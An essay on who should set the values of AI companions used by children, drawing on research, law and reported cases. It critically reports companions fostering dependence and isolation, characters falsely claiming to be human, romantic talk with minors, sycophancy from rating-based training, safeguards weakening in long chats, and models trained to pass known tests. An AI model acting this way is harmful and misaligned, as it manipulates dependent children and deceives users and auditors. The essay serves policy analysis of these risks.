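In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) look for a minimum standard that any relationship between a person and an AI assistant should meet. They take four values from ethical writing on human relationships. Benefit means that a relationship should not keep harming someone more than it helps them. Flourishing means room to grow as a person, and autonomy means making choices without manipulation or coercion. Care requires the more powerful party to attend to the needs of the one who depends on it. Since software can't care,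 that duty falls on the developer.

Replies suggesting forgiveness, frankness or a few days with other classmates could all pass this test. "You don't need her, you have me" fails it on flourishing and autonomy. The minimum rules out some replies without choosing among the rest. It isn't neutral, and Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on Western traditions and that people elsewhere might choose differently. But it divides the problem into two more manageable questions about who sets the minimum and who chooses among the replies that meet it.

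### The company

A company can act faster than anyone else. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o in about a day, which no parent or legislature could have done. A company also has records of many children's conversations, so it can detect a fault that would look like a one-off in a single home. And if families dislike the idea of friendship built into one company's companion, they can in principle buy a different company's.

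The problem is that the company makes money from the friendship. Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google, expect commercial incentives to favour products that satisfy short-term wants. Developers often train on what users click or rate highly because that is easier to measure than what users would want on reflection. Huntington, a Columbia law professor, adds in *AI Companions and Family Law* that even well-meaning developers may not know which social interests are at stake or how to serve them.

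Companies can answer that a bad reputation loses them customers, and it does when the fault is easy to quote, as FoloToy found when its bear talked about matches. A companion that slowly replaces a child's friends gives critics nothing like that to quote. Whoever chooses the values, the company will have to build them into the product, but that is a poor reason to let it be the only judge of the result.

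### Parents and the child's open future

Parents know the child and live with the consequences. Different families also make different choices, so their mistakes can do less damage than a single company's mistake repeated across a million families.

Parents notice values in a companion's replies. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yu, Cao and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States: five experts in a pilot, then eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Participants commented aloud on excerpts from real Character.AI chats. The researchers chose eight excerpts from 253 conversations donated by 11 users aged 13 to 21, and showed each main-study participant up to four. Most interviews took two to three hours.

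One mother had tried to teach her children the value of commitment, so she objected to a scene that resembled cheating. Other parents disliked how casually characters treated sex, even where nothing explicit happened. Parents wanted settings they could adjust to their own rules, with five to ten concrete examples for each level, since "Level 2" alone would mean nothing to them. The sample was small and self-selected, so it shows the kinds of objections parents raise but not how common they are.

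The philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" suggests a limit on those settings. Feinberg used the term "rights-in-trust" for rights that children can't exercise yet, such as choosing a religion, but that adults can destroy in advance. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes his comparison with a baby's right to walk down the pavement, which someone would violate now by cutting off the baby's legs. Feinberg accepted that parents teach their own values, provided the child also meets other influences. On that view, parents could have a companion recommend forgiveness or explain their faith, but not have it warn the child against everyone outside the faith.

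The hard case for Feinberg was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, points out that Feinberg accepted the result. Feinberg thought two years of school mattered little to the child but might determine whether the sect survived. Bandman finds this hard to reconcile with Feinberg's hope of sending children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

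Millum argues that the right to an open future can't settle such disputes. Protecting every option an adult might choose would demand far too much, because a child who spent her early years on the violin would be wronged if she could otherwise have become a footballer. If the right protects only a reasonable range of options, something else has to determine which ones belong in it. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, adds that Amish parents also want their children to live by values the children themselves endorse, so freely holding a belief can't be all that Feinberg meant by an open future.

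These objections matter less for companions than for schools. Millum lists reading and responding to social cues among the skills children learn. Any reasonable range of skills would include making and keeping friends, because an Amish farmer needs to do that as much as an astronaut does. Parents can therefore claim wide authority over what a companion teaches about religion or forgiveness, but very little over whether it teaches the child to distrust other people.

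A parent can also use a companion to disguise the source of advice. If a mother secretly writes the instructions for her daughter's "friend", the girl hears the family's view from both and may mistake the companion's agreement for independent support. The mother could avoid this by telling her daughter what she asked the companion to do.

### The child

In *Yoder*, Justice William Douglas thought the Amish children deserved a hearing because their own futures were at stake. A teenager has a similar claim to be heard about her companion, which acts as her friend and may hold secrets she has told nobody else. The experts Yu and colleagues interviewed wanted companies to alert parents only in a crisis, such as repeated talk of self-harm. One participant thought no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents. Many parents also wanted alerts about sex,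 drugs and bullying.

Letting the child decide everything would be a mistake. Under the medical standard that Manzini and colleagues describe, valid consent requires the capacity to decide, a free choice and enough information. An eight-year-old may lack the capacity, and strong attachment can undermine free choice at any age. A child's immediate wishes may also conflict with her deeper ones. A lonely 13-year-old may want another hour of chat and also want somebody to sit with at lunch. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares satisfying the immediate wish to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

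But the conflict is a reason to ask her about both wishes. A company could let a young child choose the companion's name and jokes, give a 15-year-old more control over its manner and the subjects it remembers, and let anyone end a chat at once. It could also ask her what she would like to be different in a month. Adults tend to skip this step. Yu and colleagues used young people's chats but did not interview the young people about them, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

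### The state

In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington '96 on AI Companions*, Huntington argues that relationships are not a purely private matter, giving examples from family law: people must reach a certain age to marry, parents must send their children to school, and therapists need a licence before they see clients. The state sets such rules in advance when one side of a relationship has much more power, as a technology company does over a child. A law also binds every company, so a company that makes its companion less clingy doesn't lose customers to competitors with clingier ones.

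China's Measures prohibit emotional dependence, but they also require companions to respect the state's political values. The danger is that any government, even an elected one, may be tempted to use its power over how a child's companion behaves to dictate what the companion believes.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends rules on design features over rules on content. This works well for time limits and notifications, but a ban on telling a child "I love you" is a rule on content. A better test might be whether a rule stops a company from using a child's attachment or tells the child what to think. That test would allow a ban on begging a child to stay but not a rule requiring a particular answer about Taiwan.

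### Professionals and public bodies

Therapists already have rules for relationships in which one person confides and the other is paid. Manzini and colleagues suggest therapists' combination of friendliness and emotional distance as a model for AI assistants. Professionals and parents may also notice different dangers. In the interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or a single flirtation as high risk, while experts looked for dependence or distress that grew over time. A companion needs both kinds of check, because a single message can be an emergency, and isolation can also develop over many messages that each seem harmless.

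But expertise doesn't settle questions of value. The experts liked replies that offered several perspectives and helped young people explore who they were. Parents more often wanted replies that supported the rules at home. Yu and colleagues give the example of a companion that affirms a teenager's same-sex attraction, which an expert might consider supportive and a conservative parent might consider harmful. One participant suggested that the companion support the teenager but also ask, "What does your family think?" She worried that contradicting hostile parents could put the teenager at risk. Psychologists can help judge that risk without deciding what the family ought to believe.

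A public body could include parents and young people alongside psychologists, and publish the reasons for its decisions. It would be most useful on questions that evidence can answer, such as whether certain ways of saying goodbye make children stay longer than they meant to.

The claims are more compatible than they seem. Legislators could set a short list of things no companion may do to a child, and professionals could test for them. Parents could choose among the remaining values, with the child taking over more of those choices with age. The company would carry out these choices and answer for failures. It would also have to disclose the companion's values and aims so that parents know what they are choosing and professionals know what to test against.

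### What a company could disclose

Interview participants wanted to know more than a character's name and story. One asked, "What did the designers want the conversation to look like". Another thought parents and young people should know "what value and behavior they are designed to model", and it would take more than one document to cover both points.

| What the company discloses | Who could use it | What people could have learned in an earlier case | What it would miss |
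|---|---|---|---|
| That the companion is AI | The child | Character.AI characters that claimed to be real were lying | How the companion treats the child |
| The system prompt and character definition | Parents, journalists, researchers | xAI wanted Ani to be jealous | Habits from tuning, such as Grok's searches for Musk's views |
| The behaviour document | Parents, child safety groups, regulators | Meta allowed romantic talk with children | Whether the model follows the rules, as GPT-4o did not |
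| Training targets and usage goals | Researchers, auditors, regulators | OpenAI had begun to reward thumbs-up ratings | Effects that nobody intended |
| Test results | Parents, shops, doctors, regulators | Kumma's safeguards weakened in long conversations | Anything the company did not test, and later changes |

The last two rows would be the hardest for a parent to read and probably the most useful. If OpenAI had announced its thumbs-up signal beforehand, critics such as Ryan Lowe could have objected in time. Test results help only if someone has run the right test. A maker that tested its bear with a five-minute conversation would have found nothing alarming to publish.

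Parents need a summary, and Yu and colleagues propose character cards, or "nutrition labels", that give a character's stated age, tone, likely behaviour and limits. An invented card for Jun, the sarcastic best friend on Character.AI, might read: "Plays a 15-year-old. Written by a user. Takes your side in quarrels. In 200 test chats about a falling-out, suggested talking to the friend in 58 and insulted the friend in 41. The company trains the model partly on users' ratings." A parent or a 13-year-old could read that in half a minute.

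Some participants also proposed age ratings like those for films. One said she wouldn't want her 16-year-old son discussing explicit violence with Michael Myers, the killer in the *Halloween* films. Such ratings are familiar, but a chatbot is harder to rate than a film because its responses change from one conversation to the next. Another participant noticed that a character who claimed to be 14 talked like an adult grooming a child. A rating based on the character's description would not have reflected this, much as parents could learn little about Ani from the App Store's age rating for Grok. Raters would have to hold long conversations with each character and repeat them after every major update.

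### Trade secrets and ways around safeguards

Companies have a fair reason to keep some details of a companion's design and training private. A competitor could copy a carefully written persona, or use the exact weights in a reward model to skip months of work. But a company can disclose that user ratings influence training without publishing the weights, and it can show the details to an auditor bound by confidentiality. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic publishes its constitution, and both remain leading developers.

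Willison, in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, finds it understandable but frustrating that Meta kept its rule book confidential, and wants AI companies to be more open about such decisions. The rule book's sample replies make a strong case for publishing it. A parent can object at once to a romantic reply written for an eight-year-old, but can't do much with a promise of "age-appropriate" conversation. Publishing that reply would mainly have embarrassed Meta, and the prospect of embarrassment might have stopped someone from approving it.

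Publication could also help people get around safeguards. A list of the words that trigger a filter would tell a teenager exactly which words to avoid, but a company could state that its companion won't engage in sexual roleplay with minors without revealing how to evade the filter. Keeping a prompt secret may not stop people determined to defeat a safeguard, since someone posted what appeared to be Ani's instructions on launch day. Most parents, however, would not know how to look for a prompt.

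Tests should not be fully disclosed, because a company that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them. Testers should publish their methods, results and a few example questions, and keep the other questions secret.

### Do notices change anything?

Legislators have chosen a notice that the companion is AI more often than any other form of disclosure, but there is little evidence that it works. Common Sense Media's testers soon stopped noticing the warning on Character.AI, and children can know that a chatbot is a program and still treat it as a friend. Robert Mahari told Tech Policy Press that most users probably know a companion isn't human and use it because it meets a need, and that a disclaimer doesn't change this. He added that the companion may contradict the disclaimer.

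Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human might even do harm. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, warns in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that isolated people could feel "even more alone" if told their one source of support isn't human. According to Kokal (2026), Laestadius and her co-author also think reminders could encourage people to confide more, although what they reveal lacks the legal protection of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. In MSUToday (2026), they say that mandatory reminders lack strong research support. They made these points in an opinion piece and did not report a trial of reminders, so the harm is plausible but not established.

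Reminders are therefore hard to time. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, which is when Laestadius's warning applies most strongly. The same article recommends that companions answer truthfully when users ask what they are, as Utah already requires of mental health chatbots. Answering when asked seems safer for a child in distress. Researchers could compare this rule with periodic reminders by measuring what children understand, how lonely they feel and whether they go on to confide in a person.

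These findings count against relying on notices to children, but not against publishing training targets or test results, which adults could act on for them. In the same way, the adults who choose and inspect car seats can use safety reports that a six-year-old can't read.

### A duty of loyalty to the child

If disclosure were the only requirement, a company could publish a bad aim and keep pursuing it. A duty of loyalty would require the company to put the child's interests ahead of its own whenever the two conflict. Manzini and colleagues note that a friendly manner leads users to assume an assistant is on their side, and that personal service leads them to expect loyalty. They compare developers to doctors and therapists, who owe special duties to the people who depend on them. They don't apply the same legal framework to AI, but they think the moral reasons behind it plausibly extend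 to companies whose products meet basic needs such as companionship.

Suppose a father decides to stop paying for his ten-year-old's companion. A duty of loyalty might require the company to give the family notice, let the character say a kind goodbye and let the girl keep the stories they made up together. It would be disloyal to have the character plead with her to change her father's mind. Manzini and colleagues argue that developers should at least take steps to protect users when a service ends. Such steps would have mattered to the teenagers who lost their characters on Character.AI.

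A duty of loyalty requires someone to know what is good for the child, which seems to reopen only part of the dispute over values. People don't have to agree on what makes a good childhood to see that a plea to renew a subscription serves the company. The duty would apply mainly where the company gains from a child's attachment, and would leave questions such as when to forgive to families.

Loyalty also shouldn't mean always taking the child's side against everyone else. Manzini and colleagues suggest limiting loyalty to one user where it would disproportionately harm others. A companion can be loyal to a boy and still tell him that he owes his classmate an apology.

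Proving a breach could be hard. Mahari points out that the harm often comes from what users do later, such as withdrawing from other people, and that the causes are difficult to trace. He would rather the law mandate responsible design than rely on liability. A loyalty duty could avoid part of the problem by applying to the company's decision. A court would ask whether the company released a version it knew kept children chatting in ways that harmed their friendships, and nobody would have to prove that the chatbot ended a particular child's friendship.

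### Different targets and outside audit

Loyalty would mean little if staff still had to get children to chat for more hours. Knox and colleagues list engagement targets among the likely causes of harmful traits, and cite XiaoIce, a companion whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. Most of the causal links they propose are hypotheses for others to test, but companies don't have to wait for proof of every link before changing the target.

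Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion (the figures here are invented). Children chat with version A for 50 minutes a day, and 20% of those who mention a quarrel with a friend say later that they talked to the friend. With version B, they chat for 30 minutes, and 45% talk to the friend. A company that wants longer use releases A, while one that rejects any version with a worse record on friendships releases B, even if A brings in more money.

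The new target could also go wrong if the company only counted how often the companion mentioned friends, because training might then produce a chatbot that ended every reply with "Talk to a friend!" The company would do better to combine several measures, such as what children say a month later, how independent reviewers judge a sample of chats, and whether children can leave easily. It would also treat long use as a possible sign of trouble, which is close to Mahari's view that time spent is probably a key indicator of unhealthy use.

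A company could design a companion for children to outgrow. Knox and colleagues recall the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it. Its death upset many children, but some well-kept Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left. A companion for a child who has just changed schools could similarly be designed to leave once she has settled in. A company that depends on subscription renewals has little reason to build one unless somebody else pays, perhaps a school or a health service.

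Outsiders would still have to check that the company used the targets it announced. A fuller audit than California's would examine the targets, the comparisons between versions and the reasons for each release. The auditor would also run the tests with simulated children and publish the results, instead of leaving both to the company.

An auditor that the company chooses and pays may hesitate to fail its client. A public body could instead assign the auditor and collect the fee from the company, so that the auditor wouldn't lose its next job over a harsh report.
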